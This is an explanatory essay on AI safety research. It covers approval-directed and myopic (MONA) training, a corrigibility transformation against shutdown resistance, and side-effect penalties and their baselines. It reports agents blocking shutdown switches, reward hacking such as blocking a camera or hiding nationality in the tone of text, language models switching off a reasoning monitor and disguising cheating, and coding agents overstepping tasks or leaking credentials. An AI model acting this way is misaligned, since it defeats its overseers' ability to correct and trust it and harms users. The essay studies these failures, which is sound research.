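Scoring an agent's actions as it chooses them removes the usual reason to resist shutdown. An agent that cares only about the score of its present action gains nothing from still running tomorrow. But such an agent is useful only if whoever sets the scores considers the later effects of its actions, and doing so can restore the reason to resist. If the score is a forecast of future success, it falls whenever a shutdown is likely, so the agent can score higher by preventing one.

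Scoring each action instead of its outcome amounts to using a Markov reward that ignores the next state, with a discount factor of 0. As with Turner's objectives over action-observation histories, this creates no built-in incentive to survive, because two actions that lead to the same result can get different scores.

### Acting on somebody's approval

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an early proposal of this kind. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh usually doesn't rate anything, so the score depends on what he would say if asked.

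Hugh predicts the consequences of Arthur's actions, and he should rate one action higher than another if he expects it to have better consequences. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Suppose Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for the detour and −100 for driving across if the bridge collapses. Driving across then has an expected rating of $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$, so Arthur takes the detour.

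Arthur has no goal of his own to protect. He blocks his off switch only if he expects Hugh to approve, and he changes how he makes decisions if Hugh would approve of that. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur works carelessly, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. But Arthur plays the chess moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if Arthur could find better ones. Christiano hoped to reduce this limitation by giving the hypothetical Hugh more time, computers and assistants, or by having him rate each small step of Arthur's search for a move.

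Christiano mainly worried that Arthur might need internal goals to predict Hugh's ratings. For example, Arthur might choose which calculations to run because they improve his predictions. Christiano answered that Hugh could rate those choices too, but left open whether anybody could realistically build such an agent.

### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. It is *myopic*, or short-sighted, because it improves each action only for that action's own reward, and an overseer supplies the foresight. In state $s$, the agent should learn to take the action $a$ that maximises

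$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 per step for deliveries, and its owner will switch it off after this step unless it spends the step blocking the switch. With discount factor $\gamma$, delivering now is worth 1, while blocking is worth nothing now and $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later, so the robot blocks the switch if $\gamma$ is above 1/2. With $\gamma = 0$ it delivers the parcel, but it would also never charge its battery, because charging earns nothing in the present step. The overseer can fix this by adding a reward of 3 for charging a low battery and leaving blocking the switch unrewarded.

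Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. An agent has a *control incentive* on something if controlling it directly could raise the agent's score. A MONA agent has such an incentive on its present state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. It therefore still has a reason to mislead the person who rates its present action.

The experiments concerned *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer didn't want. None involved shutdown, but the structure is similar, since an early action benefits the agent only through later rewards. In the main comparisons, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same feedback, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let later rewards influence earlier actions.

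In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on a better, held-out set. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on the held-out tests.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model almost never mentioned nationality, but it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score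 barely changed and was about as high as an agent could get without using nationality.

The last environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box in the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes, while the one-step agent pushed in one box as intended. When approval was less reliable, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task consistently, but some planning horizons long enough for the task were still too short for the camera trick. A follow-up, *MONA three month later*, reports that MONA also stopped agents that had already learned the trick from using it.

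### When the overseer looks at results

The protection disappears if approval depends on the action's actual outcome. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by letting a frozen model decide on the loan and checking the result. The agent couldn't coordinate with its later self, but it learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the text, and the frozen model's decisions depended on the tone.

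The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action seems likely to work, without checking whether it did. Farquhar and colleagues had suggested prediction markets as a source of approval, but *MONA three month later* rules out prediction markets and any other highly accurate simulator. An agent scored on an accurate simulation has nearly the same incentives as one scored on the real outcome.

Rohin Shah, one of MONA's developers, would relax this for small steps. In the discussion of *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, he recommended showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action. A commenter asked whether training would produce actions that look good to the judges but achieve nothing. Shah replied that an overseer might carelessly approve a click on a restaurant's "Menu" link, but would then approve going back and clicking "Book". Such an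 agent would be inefficient but not useless. This answer is reasonable for a weak agent that books tables, but it doesn't cover an agent that can persuade its overseer, and the theorem doesn't remove the incentive to do so.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method changes what training rewards but doesn't guarantee what a model will pursue. Language models trained to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs, and a model could pick up long-term aims elsewhere in its training. The method also limits an agent to plans whose value a human can foresee. Such an agent would probably not have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant.

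### A button marked "Please Shut Down"

An agent could keep all its foresight if its actions were scored using its own forecasts instead of the overseer's. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the *action value*, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect under its original goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If a designer makes $Q(s,a)$ the reward for the action and sets the discount factor to 0, the agent behaves as it did before. The forecast includes the risk of shutdown, so an action that prevents shutdown still scores well.

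Hudson adds three steps to break this link. The full *corrigibility transformation* works as follows:

1. Set the discount factor to 0 and reward each action with its action value.
2. Let the agent choose, along with each action, whether to refuse or accept any authorised update or shutdown request that arrives. Refusing takes no resources and really works.
3. Score the action as though the agent had refused, whichever it chose.
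4. Add a small bonus $\delta$ for choosing to accept, whether or not a request arrives.

If $a_0$ means taking action $a$ and refusing, and $a_1$ means taking it and accepting, the new rewards are

$$R_C(s,a_0) = Q(s,a_0), \qquad R_C(s,a_1) = Q(s,a_0) + \delta.$$

In Hudson's informal account, *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, the "Shutdown" button becomes a "Please Shut Down" button.

One of the test worlds is a grid where the direct route to a goal crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request 90% of the time. The agent can first make a detour to press a button that disables the tile. The action values in this table are invented. Reaching the goal is worth 10 by the direct route and 8 if the agent presses the button first, and the bonus is 1. An agent that takes the direct route and accepts requests reaches the goal one time in ten, for an average value of 1.

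| Route and choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct, accept | 1 | 11 |
| Button, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Button, accept | 8 | 9 |

If the agent can't refuse, the button is the better choice under the original goal, by 8 to 1. If it can refuse, the best choice is to take the direct route and refuse, and the button only wastes time. After the transformation, the best choice is to take the direct route and accept. The agent also has no reason to provoke a request, since it gets the bonus without one. A bonus of 0.01 would work just as well, because it only has to break the tie between accepting and refusing.

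The score for accepting depends on what the agent could have expected if it had refused. Refusing is the agent's own choice, so it provides no information about the world that the agent could exploit, unlike the absence of a button press in the original formula for utility indifference.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions in every state would stay the same even if authorised requests no longer changed its goal in some or all states. Under the theorem, the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal is *basic*, meaning that its rewards don't depend on which goal the agent has. A goal that awards a point for every day the agent keeps it is not basic.

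The performance guarantee needs a second condition, that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal, apart from any change to the goal itself. The agent then takes the same routes as it would if it had the original goal and could refuse requests freely, and it does just as well by the original standard until the first request arrives. The condition fails if, for example, people cooperate more with agents they can correct, but Hudson expects this to favour the transformed goal.

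The definition of corrigibility allows ties. If the button were on the direct route and took no effort to press, pressing it and leaving it alone would both score 11, so the agent might press it. Hudson acknowledges that the transformation doesn't discourage blocking requests when this takes no effort, and recommends making the channels take effort to disrupt. The agent will also block requests if this helps with something else. If the way past the button were a shortcut worth 10.5, the agent would take it and disable the tile, even though it had no incentive to avoid shutdown itself.

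For the same reason, the agent might build helpers that nobody can correct. An extended version of the proposal also lets the agent refuse updates to every agent it creates, and scores its actions as if it had refused all these updates. The penalty for creating an uncorrectable agent is larger than any possible gain. But this version needs a definition of what counts as creating an agent, and Hudson concedes that no comprehensive one exists.

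### Moving the reward or restoring the discount

Suppose the designer scores the state that follows the action, and a switched-off agent is worth 0. In the example, taking the direct route and accepting now averages $1 + \delta$, pressing the button and accepting gives $8 + \delta$, and taking the direct route and refusing gives 10. No bonus $\delta$ makes the agent take the direct route and accept. It refuses if $\delta$ is less than 2, and if $\delta$ is more than 2 it presses the button and then "accepts" a request that can no longer arrive.

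Hudson proves a related result for overrides that arrive while an action is under way. If the available actions meet a certain condition, any goal whose reward depends on an action's consequences can give the agent a reason to avoid such an override.

A reward that doesn't depend on the next state can also be given before the action takes effect. This matters if the agent can tamper with its own forecasts. An agent rewarded after the action takes effect would gain by changing every forecast to 1,000, but if the reward comes first, the old forecasts determine its amount.

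Restoring the discount factor makes the agent's later rewards count in its decision. Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and an agent that is still running at the next step can earn another $10 + \delta$. With a bonus of 1, taking the direct route and accepting is worth $11 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 11 = 11.55$, while refusing is worth $10 + 0.5 \times 11 = 15.5$. With a bonus of 10, taking the direct route and accepting is worth 21 and refusing is worth 20, but pressing the button and accepting is worth 28. The larger bonus makes the agent more willing to accept requests, but also gives it more to gain by preventing them.

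### Shutdown tiles, fruit and a monitor

Hudson tested the transformation in the two worlds from the discussion of fixed bonuses. The first is the grid above with a second, unauthorised shutdown tile. Hudson trained small neural networks under five reward schemes, with 64 runs each. With the transformation, agents accepted an authorised shutdown in 89% of runs when both tiles were active and 92% when only the authorised one was. Both figures are close to the maximum, since the tile sent a request only 90% of the time. When the authorised tile was off, these agents always reached their destination. No other scheme reached 10% acceptance of authorised shutdown.

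Agents that could not refuse requests also rarely shut down. They disabled the authorised tile in 63% of runs when both tiles were active and in 80% when only the authorised tile was active. The theory predicts this behaviour for an agent that can avoid requests but not reject them.

The fruit-picking world gave similar results. Agents with the transformed goal accepted an update in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on how much fruit there was. A large fixed bonus for updates worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, with 96% accepted, but acceptance fell to 74% where fruit was scarce. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervision. In the richest environment, they picked about five unsupervised unripe fruits per run and only 0.3 supervised ones, although both kinds were equally common.

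Hudson also gave three language models 64 coding tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat, and another model monitored their reasoning. When the models could switch off the monitor, Kimi-K2.5 did so in 87.5% of tasks, GPT-OSS-120B in 32.8% and GLM-5-Turbo in 100%. Hudson then told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, without actually disabling it. The rates fell to 3.1%, 0% and 0% respectively, and the models still passed the tests in 86% to 97% of tasks.

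The fall in these rates mainly shows that the models can follow an instruction, since the new prompt told them to leave the monitor on. The drop in Kimi-K2.5's attempts to disguise its cheating is more informative, because the new prompt didn't mention disguise. Its reasoning showed such attempts in 42% of cases when it couldn't disable the monitor and 47% when it could, but in only 0.2% with the new prompt. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show whether a model would learn such a goal from transformed rewards.

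### What remains of the original goal

The action values still come from a goal about outcomes, so the agent pursues that goal in full until somebody corrects it. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* describes an AI that wants only paperclips and stops partway through a takeover when someone says "please stop". Somebody has to notice in time, and the transformation doesn't make the agent keep people informed. The agent still has a reason to resist people who use unauthorised means, such as cutting its power. Hudson accepts that an agent may do permanent damage before anyone corrects it, and treats caution about irreversible actions as a separate problem.

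The forecasts also assume that the agent will keep refusing to shut down, so it may spend the morning preparing for an afternoon when it will be off, like the delivery robot under Thornley's rule. But Hudson's agent could actually refuse, so its forecast describes an ordinary afternoon and doesn't depend on a bizarre way of surviving a shutdown.

Errors in the forecasts don't affect the choice between accepting and refusing, because both scores use the same estimate, but they can affect which route the agent takes. If the agent believes that refusing fails 30% of the time, the direct route is worth 7 and the button 8, so the agent presses the button. Hudson suggests making the forecast conditional on the refusal succeeding, which restores the direct route's value to 10.

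To keep the forecasts accurate, the agent must sometimes refuse during training. Hudson conjectures that the rate of refusals could fall towards zero, but hasn't proved it. A commenter on *Defining corrigible and useful goals* objected that the agent first needs long experience in an environment where it isn't corrigible, and that this seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that using a pretrained model would shorten this phase, and that the danger of training outside a simulation applies to any powerful AI.

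The same commenter questioned the assumption that agents consider only what their present action causes. An agent might instead treat its choice as settling what it does in every similar situation. Even with a discount factor of 0, it could then protect the reward at its next step, reasoning that it had protected its current reward at the previous step. Hudson expects training to select against such reasoning and suggests training against it directly if necessary, but doubts that this would be robust.

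## What must a side-effect penalty remember about the past?

An agent that accepts every correction can still do permanent damage before anyone corrects it. Side-effect penalties address this by lowering the agent's reward when it changes the world in ways its task doesn't require. A penalty compares the world with a *baseline*, and each common baseline needs a different record of the past. The simplest is a snapshot of the starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to undo other people's changes. A simulation of what would have happened without the agent removes that reason, but the agent may then undo its own work. Looking back only one step avoids both problems, but gives the agent no reason to repair side effects it caused earlier.

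### Task reward minus a penalty

A robot can walk around a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty instead. After each action, the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}, s'_{t+1}),$$

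where $r$ is the task reward, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the *deviation measure*, which turns the difference between the two states into a number, and $\beta$ is a weight. Suppose a detour around the vase loses 1 point, an omelette earns 50, and the penalty for breaking a vase or some eggs is 5. The robot then takes the detour and makes the omelette.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why designers want a side-effect penalty. The task is fairly easy to describe, but the reward must also cover everything that should stay as it is. People have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so a penalty for large changes can roughly replace a list of those things.

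In this section, $d$ counts differences. The two best-known measures, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, are based on the agent's options instead.

### What each baseline takes as input

| Baseline | Baseline state | Input | Type of objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the state when the agent started | the current state and the first state | state-based |
| Inaction since the start | the state the world would be in by now if the agent had never acted | the current state, the first state, the elapsed time and a simulated alternative past | counterfactual-dependent |
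| Stepwise inaction | the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped its last action | the previous state, the last action and its result, and a simulated idle step | counterfactual-dependent, in the form of a Markov reward |

The starting-state penalty counts as state-based because the first state stays constant throughout an episode. A robot that works in many homes would have to store a snapshot of each one. The other two penalties are counterfactual-dependent because they compare the actual world with a simulated one.

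None of the three baselines needs the agent's full history. Inaction since the start gives the same baseline state whatever the agent has done, so a clock and a simulator are enough to compute it. Stepwise inaction depends on the agent's path, but only through the previous state.

### A vase and a plate of sushi

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines with two conveyor belts, one carrying sushi to a hungry customer and the other carrying a vase towards a fall. Suppose both objects are on the same belt, in an episode of ten steps. If the robot does nothing, the vase falls and breaks and the customer eats the sushi, both in step 3. The robot earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt. After each step, $d$ adds 1 if the vase is whole in only one of the two compared states, and 1 if the sushi is eaten in only one of them. The weight $\beta$ is 1.

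| Plan | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise, next state only | Stepwise, with later effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the vase, then stand still | 42 | 42 | 50 | 42 |
| Save the vase, then take the sushi off the belt | 50 | 34 | 50 | 34 |
| Save the vase, then put it back so that it breaks in step 3 | 34 | 50 | 50 | 34 |
| Do nothing | −16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the starting-state baseline, a robot that saves the vase and stands still loses a point for the eaten sushi after each of steps 3 to 10. It can avoid this loss by taking the sushi away before the customer eats it. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *interference*.

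If the baseline is inaction since the start, the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the robot leaves it alone. But the vase breaks in the baseline, so the robot loses a point for every step in which the saved vase is still whole. It does best by collecting the 50 points and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. Standing still after saving the vase scores $50 - 8\beta$ and putting it back scores 50, so offsetting scores higher for any positive penalty weight $\beta$.

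Stepwise inaction penalizes the robot once for each action, but the simplest version detects none of the side effects in this example. Nothing reaches the end of the belt before step 3, so moving an object in step 1 or 2 doesn't immediately change whether the vase is whole or the sushi eaten. When the vase falls, it was already on the belt in the previous state, so it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing in that step.

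The designer can catch such delayed effects by adding *inaction rollouts*. These simulate the robot standing idle after it takes an action and after it skips that action, then compare the two futures. In the last column, the comparison covers every remaining step. Saving the vase loses 8 points and putting it back loses another 8, so the robot saves it and then stands still.

Splitting a penalty into steps doesn't by itself prevent offsetting. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) review a version that penalizes each step for the increase in deviation from the inaction baseline. Without discounting, the intermediate deviations cancel when the penalties are added, as the potentials did earlier. The agent and the baseline start in the same state, so the total penalty is $d(s_T, s'_T)$, which depends only on the final state and its counterfactual. A robot that saves the vase and stands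 still would get 49, and one that puts it back would still get 50.

In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, simple learning agents behaved much as this example predicts. With the starting-state baseline, penalties based on the agents' options led them to take the sushi off the belt. With inaction since the start, most penalties led them to put the vase back. The exceptions were mainly penalties that counted only irreversible losses, so taking the vase off the belt carried no penalty to offset. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agents avoided both failures under every measure. They could simulate idle steps perfectly, which a robot in a real restaurant could not do.

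### When undoing is the right thing to do

Stepwise inaction also removes good reasons for an agent to undo its actions. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to open the front door to go shopping. Lindner and colleagues add a wind that will knock over a vase inside if the door stays open. Suppose the penalty for the broken vase is 8. The robot loses 8 points when it opens the door, because the penalty is computed from a rollout in which it never acts again. It doesn't regain those points by closing the door. If $d$ counts changes in either direction, closing the door loses it another 8, because the vase now stays whole when it would otherwise have broken.

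Another of Vika's examples is a car that accelerates towards a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. The car loses points for the predicted collision as soon as it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, it would hit the pedestrian if it did nothing, so driving on adds no further penalty, while braking probably does. The inaction-since-the-start baseline gives the right incentive in both cases, because if they had done nothing from the start, the robot would have left the door shut and the car would never have reached the crossing.

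Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both reverse something the robot did earlier. The history helps identify what the robot is responsible for. If the owner opened the door to air the hall, the robot should leave it open, though the present state looks the same as if the robot had opened it. But a record of events doesn't show that saving the vase was the purpose of the task and opening the door only a means to an end. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The robot could then reverse any of its effects except the consequences of reaching its goal. They don't know how to extend this to tasks without a distinct goal state.

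Vika would put the purpose into the task reward. Instead of giving 50 points once, the designer could give 5 for each step that ends with the vase off the belt. If the baseline is inaction since the start, saving the vase and standing still earns $50 - 8 = 42$, while putting it back earns 5. The robot can still close doors behind it, because the reward protects only the vase.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that follows from the completed task. Some tasks also have no moment of completion. And the agent gains a reason to resist shutdown, since it keeps getting points after the work is done. If switching the robot off stops its reward after step 4, it gets 20 points from the task instead of 50.

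If task rewards are rare, Vika suggests restarting the simulation of inaction from the current state whenever the agent earns one. After the robot has saved the vase, an idle robot would leave it where it is, so putting it back counts as a deviation. Calculating the penalty then requires knowing when the agent last earned a reward and what state the world was in at that time, which the present state may not show.

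How long ago the agent acted can matter too. Naiff and Goel argue that short-term offsetting is often useful, but that reversing an old change can cause severe harm because people may have made decisions based on it. A robot that moves a shelf to clean behind it should move it back the same day. Moving it back a year later could be dangerous, because someone may have put a cot in the old spot.

### When doing nothing is a bad baseline

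Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving along a winding road and would crash if it did nothing at any moment. Spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but somebody has to define such a baseline for each task.

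Lindner and colleagues point out a similar problem with rollouts. If a robot jumps over a puddle, the rollout assumes it stops acting in mid-air, so the penalty includes a bad landing that the robot would have avoided. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next. For the shopping robot, a plan to close the door could then reduce the penalty for opening it.

In a chaotic world, nearly every action leads to a different future. A robot that crosses a room disturbs the air and may change the weather weeks later. A penalty that counts such changes would stop the robot from moving, and giving the penalty less weight might allow real damage. An agent that predicts better has to count more of these effects.

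### An AI that might never have been switched on

An early proposal addressed chaos by comparing probabilities instead of single futures. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the objective

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is its task, $R$ measures its impact and $\mu$ is a weight. They send the signal that switches the AI on through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. Call the signal's arrival $X$ and its failure $\neg X$. The AI then compares the future it expects given $X$ with the future it expects given $\neg X$.

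To ignore trivial differences, they describe each world $w$ by a list $V_w$ of millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any such list:

$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|.$$

If some list has a probability of 2% without the AI and 5% with it, the penalty $R$ is at least 0.03. Suppose the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this tips a close election. The future is then very different from what it would have been, but if the AI couldn't have predicted the result, the probabilities barely differ and the impact counts as low.

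Finding the right penalty weight $\mu$ is risky. A designer could start with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a small reduction could take the AI straight from doing nothing to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe weight at all, because news that the AI had acted could itself change the world.

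One of their solutions uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each considers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds, the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so the AI's own impact stays low. In the actual world, both AIs are on and the laser hits. This stops working if the AIs are robots that can see each other, since each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it move.

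As with utility indifference, the score depends on the agent's own probability estimates, so $R$ isn't a fixed function of histories. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore worry about an AI that modifies the part of itself that makes these estimates. An AI committed to low impact should avoid such a modification, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't find that argument fully reassuring.

### Reading the past from the present

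All these penalties apply equally to welcome and unwelcome changes unless the deviation measure distinguishes them. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* gives the example of a robot that buys coffee instead of making it, because making it would affect the water and the coffee maker.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use the starting state as evidence of what people want. When a robot arrives, its owner has already been living in the room. Their algorithm considers the possible pasts and looks for the reward parameters $\theta$ that best explain the state $s_0$ the robot finds:

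$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts that end in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

Suppose the owner has crossed the room ten times, and someone who didn't care about the vase would have had a 50% chance of breaking it on each crossing. A careless owner's vase would survive with a probability of $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%, so an intact vase is strong evidence that she cares about it. The algorithm needs no record of those crossings, but it does need a model of how the room works and a rough estimate of how long she has lived there. It produces a state-based reward, and the designer then adds a reward for the task.

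In one gridworld, a toy train ran around a track. An agent with a starting-state penalty immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. Shah and colleagues' agent left it running because the train's position was not evidence of what the owner wanted. In another gridworld, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running, so the agent inferred that the owner wanted a working train. It put in the remaining battery, even when its task didn't mention the train. Agents with a starting-state or reachability penalty failed to do this because they treated using the battery as a side effect.

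The method fails when the past contains no relevant choice. When the owner's route never passed near the vase, even a careless owner would have left it whole, so the agent walked through the vase. Shah and colleagues note that their method also wouldn't infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because the oxygen is there despite what people do. The inference also depends on how long the algorithm assumes the owner has been acting. If it assumes that she had 100 steps to pick apples and finds two in her basket, it concludes that she doesn't care much about apples.

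### Side effects in language-model agents

Designers of recent tests for language-model agents must also choose whether to check the final state or the history. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checks the final state. In one task, a user asks for a script that appends one file to another without duplicating the content if it runs again. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file. On average, four agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of 150 coding tasks, but only 37% without causing the specific harm that each test checked for.

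The 37% doesn't estimate how often agents work safely in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which a weaker agent had already caused harm. Their tests also miss temporary changes. If an agent opens a private file to everyone and later restores the permissions, the final state shows no sign of the exposure, just as it showed no sign of damage after the robot in the hall smashed and replaced the vase.

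*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks the record of actions instead. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. Any other change, apart from minor bookkeeping, counts as a violation. Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. Many of these violations came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question before changing anything. On the remaining tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained a violation. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal about equally often, but their violation rates were 7.5% and 23.9%.

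A list of permissions removes the need for a baseline. Other people's actions don't appear in the agent's record, so the agent has no reason to interfere with them, and undoing its own work counts as another unauthorised change. But somebody has to write the list for each task, which is the work a general penalty was supposed to save. The list can also be debatable. When three people reviewed a sample of changes, they reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the test on 72 of those, but they split on others.

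Stating the limits in the prompt can hide the problem. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), Claude Code never went beyond its task when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the prompt left this out. *SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios designed to elicit such behaviour, found it in 19.5% of tasks across various coding agents and models. In its opening example, all four agents leaked production credentials when asked to migrate a database.

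AI judges often fail to recognise side effects when they check long records. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), the best judge, GPT-5.5, correctly labelled 24.1% of 232 harmful side effects, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes. No other judge correctly labelled more than 12.1% of the side effects. Only the exact label counted as correct, so a judge may have noticed that something was wrong but called it a different kind of mistake.

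## What happens to measures of lost options when states record history?

If every state records the full history, measures of lost options penalize a harmless step as heavily as breaking a vase. These measures compare what an agent can still reach or achieve with what it could have if it had done nothing. They depend on the agent being able to return to earlier states, which is impossible if each state contains the whole past. Someone therefore has to choose a coarser description of the world for these measures to use.

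### Three ways to measure lost options

Suppose a robot stands by the window of a hall that contains a vase. The designer distinguishes four states, based on whether the robot is at the window or the door and whether the vase is whole or broken. At each step, the robot can stand still, walk to the other end of the hall, or smash the vase without moving. Nobody can mend the vase.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, starts from how quickly an agent can get from one state to another. In a world without chance, if the fastest route from $x$ to $y$ takes $N$ steps, the reachability $R(x;y)$ is $\gamma^N$. If there is no route, it is 0. The penalty for being in state $s$ when the baseline state is $s'$ is the average loss of reachability over all states:

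$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and standing still as the baseline, smashing the vase cuts the reachability of the two whole-vase states from 1 and 0.9 to 0, so the penalty is $1.9/4 = 0.475$. Walking to the door only puts two states one step further away, so its penalty is 0.0475.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses goals in place of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that the designer's reward may be wrong and want the agent to stay able to pursue the right one, whatever it is. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards $R_i$. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it estimates $Q_i(s,a)$, the most discounted reward it could collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$. If $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the penalty is

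$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Turner and colleagues also divide by a scaling term, which this example leaves out. Suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 per step while the vase is whole and another gives 1 per step while the robot is at the door. If the robot smashes the vase, it loses 9 points under the first reward and none under the second. If it walks to the door, it gains 0.9 points under the second, and the formula penalizes this gain too because it counts changes in either direction.

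*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) rewards the agent for leaving future tasks possible. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. Up to a constant factor, the reward in state $s$ is the average of $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$ over all goals $i$, where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps from $s$ to goal $i$.

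Like the starting-state baseline, this gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people, because future tasks might need the food that somebody is about to eat. A second version therefore runs a baseline policy from the start of the episode and gives credit for a task only to the extent that it would also have been possible under the baseline. In a deterministic world, it averages the smaller of $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$ and $\gamma^{N_i(s')}$ across tasks. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the reason to interfere and makes the agent's incentives match those of relative reachability.

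| Measure | Walk to the door | Smash the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 0.0475 | 0.475 |
| AUP with two auxiliary rewards | 0.9 | 9 |
| Loss of future-task reward, no baseline | 0 | 0.4275 |
| Loss of future-task reward, with baseline | 0.0475 | 0.475 |

### No way back

Now let each state contain the full history, including actions. The following derivation is our own. Let $h$ be the actual history and $h'$ the baseline history, of the same length but different. The agent can get from $h$ only to histories that begin with $h$, and no history begins with both $h$ and $h'$. Everything reachable from $h'$ is therefore unreachable from $h$, and the penalty becomes

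$$d(h;h') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \text{ begins with } h'} R(h';y).$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the actual history $h$, so every departure from the baseline carries the same penalty. If the world is deterministic and the same $b$ actions are always available, the histories form a regular tree. With $m$ steps left, the sum is then $1 + b\gamma + \dots + (b\gamma)^m$, so the penalty depends only on the time.

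In the hall, a four-step episode with three actions has $1+3+9+27+81 = 121$ possible histories, counting unfinished ones. Standing still at step one leaves 40 of them reachable. Without discounting, walking and smashing each have a penalty of $40/121$, or about 0.33, at step one and $1/121$ at the last step.

If the baseline is inaction since the start, the first departure from it determines the whole penalty. A robot that has walked to the door can smash the vase at step two without any additional penalty, because it has already lost every history in which it stood still. It also has no reason to undo its work, since it cannot restore the baseline history.

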